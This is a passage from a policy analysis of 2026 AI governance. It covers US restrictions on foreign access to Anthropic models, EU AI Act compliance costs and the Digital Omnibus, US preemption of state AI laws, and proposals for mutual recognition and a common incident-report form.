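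During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer assumes that it did so to comply with the letter. With such data, the company could enforce a future ban without cutting off its American users. Such a ban would be less disruptive for Americans and easier for the government to impose, but foreigners would be no better off.

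It could also cause legal problems for customers. A bank in Amsterdam with ten American employees might keep access for those ten and lose it for everyone else. To comply, it would have to sort its staff by nationality, which could break European rules on discrimination and data protection. This has not happened so far, because in June nobody kept access to Fable 5.

Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, concludes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that customers abroad must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind. He compares American control over AI to China's control over magnets. CEPA likewise tells allied governments that relying on American models leaves them vulnerable.

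Both are commentaries from the weeks around the shutdown, and neither measures how many customers have left American suppliers. The choice is also less stark than Froman suggests, because a customer can use an American model for most work and keep an open one as a backup. It has to test its product on both, but it no longer depends on a single government. The small European developer may need the same precaution if its engineers write code with an American model.

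Customers inside the US also depend on the government's decisions, though less heavily. Hayes and colleagues point out that a delay normally affects competing businesses equally, because they all wait together unless one is a trusted partner. But it hurts companies waiting for a particular fix. If the next version of a model fixes a security flaw, a 30-day review can leave them with the flaw for another month.

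### Evidence on costs and late releases

There is little public evidence on what the EU's duties for models cost. A Korean news article, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives an estimate of €29,300 a year for each high-risk AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants. The makers of these systems have different duties from model developers, so neither of the two companies could use the figure to plan a budget.

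A rough calculation shows that a fixed cost weighs more heavily on the small model's developer. At the 2025 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the small model cost $4.2 million to train and the large one $210 million. If, for illustration, the EU's basic documents cost either company $100,000 in staff time, that would be 2.4 per cent of the small model's training cost and 0.05 per cent of the large model's. The large model's developer would have to spend $5 million on all its EU duties, including the external tests, to carry the same relative burden.

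The real figures could be quite different. The AI Office is well placed to find them, and could ask providers to record the hours they spend on each document for a year, then publish the averages for small and large firms. Answering would take a few minutes. Lawmakers would then know whether to simplify the training summary or the technical documentation first, instead of guessing from complaints.

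Critics of EU regulation also argue that it keeps new AI products out of Europe. Two reports from the summer of 2026 support the general point, but neither concerns the AI Act's rules for models. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that Apple held back its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU, with no launch date. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, and said regulators had rejected every solution it proposed. This is the company's own account, and Apple has long opposed that law. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research that attributes slower LLM rollout to rules on personal data.

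Removing the duties for general-purpose models would not have brought Siri AI to Europe any sooner. Which law is responsible for the delay therefore matters a great deal to lawmakers, though Europeans waiting for the product may not care.

The best-documented interruptions to Europeans' use of advanced models in 2026 came from Washington. Europeans lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June, and in September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Even EU officials waited three months for access, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). These cases don't rule out delays caused by the AI Act, because companies that quietly launch a model later in Europe rarely explain why. Researchers could test whether the Act delays launches by comparing the American and European release dates of many models before and after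 August 2025, when the duties began.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has tried to reduce the burden by postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems through the Digital Omnibus. The rules for stand-alone systems now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for systems built into regulated products apply from August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for providers of general-purpose models.

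The small European developer already has to give its customers the information they need to comply with the Act, but a customer that makes a tool for screening job applicants has another 16 months before the rules for its own product apply. The developer gains little from the delay except fewer urgent questions, while the customer has time to find out whether the developer's documents are good enough.

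The Omnibus may matter more for supervision. As Christoph described the draft in May 2026, it would give the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The large American developer, which sells a chatbot based on its own model, would deal with one supervisor instead of authorities in several member states. The small European developer would benefit in the same way if it sold an app based on its own model. The drawback is that the AI Office, which is already short of staff, would have more work.

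Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not reduce those demands. The criticism is at least as fair for model providers, because the Omnibus left the compute threshold unchanged. Raising it would have helped providers just above 10^25 FLOP more than any of the changes did.

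### Attempts to override state law

In the US, simplification mostly means replacing the state laws with a single national one. Congress can do this by passing a statute that overrides them (preemption). The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but the federal government can challenge one in court.

The Trump administration has tried to limit the states' role since at least December 2025, when the president signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In early June 2026, members of both parties published a draft bill that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws.

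Colorado's law concerns unfair decisions, for example about jobs or loans, so even a victory for xAI would leave the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois in place. The large American developer should keep preparing for 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The small European developer has little at stake, because its model is too small to fall under any of those three laws.

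The elections of November 2026 have made a simple ban on state rules less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A Democratic majority may still want a national law, but probably one with binding duties, which President Trump could veto. The easiest compromise would be to make the three states' shared rules federal law, since OpenAI has endorsed that template and Illinois already allows developers to follow an equally strict federal regime. This would spare large developers some duplicate paperwork without reducing public protection.

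### Recognition and a global agreement

A national law would still leave the American company with separate duties in Europe. Governments could reduce the extra work through mutual recognition, in which each accepts another's tests or documents. Many countries do this for manufactured goods. The EU and the US have no such arrangement for foundation models.

Christoph mentions an international network on AI measurement and evaluation that is developing common approaches to testing and documentation. Its members include the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea. If they agreed on how to run a hacking test, a developer could run it once and send the result to each of them. The classified American test cannot be shared this way, so any common test would have to be added to it or replace the one that the external evaluators run.

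Uuk, citing the Financial Times, writes that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the elections, hoping that a weakened President Trump will be more willing to agree. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss the pact with Congress but expects it to take time. Technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

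Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which The Future Society and its allies want the EU to support. Britain is reportedly preparing to call for international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

The election result helps these plans less than their supporters may hope. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the president conducts foreign policy, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The administration's own policy change may matter more. After long dismissing binding safety rules, it reportedly stopped objecting to British tests in October and demanded incident reports from AI companies. It did both for national security reasons, so an agreement on security incidents has a better chance than one on copyright or discrimination.

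As a practical first step, governments could agree on a common incident form. It would ask for the facts they need in the first few days, such as what the model did, which systems it affected and whether it is still running. Each government could keep its own deadlines and penalties. After the accident on 1 September, the American company would fill in one form within 72 hours and send it to Brussels, Washington and the three states, so its engineers could spend the rest of the week finding out what went wrong.
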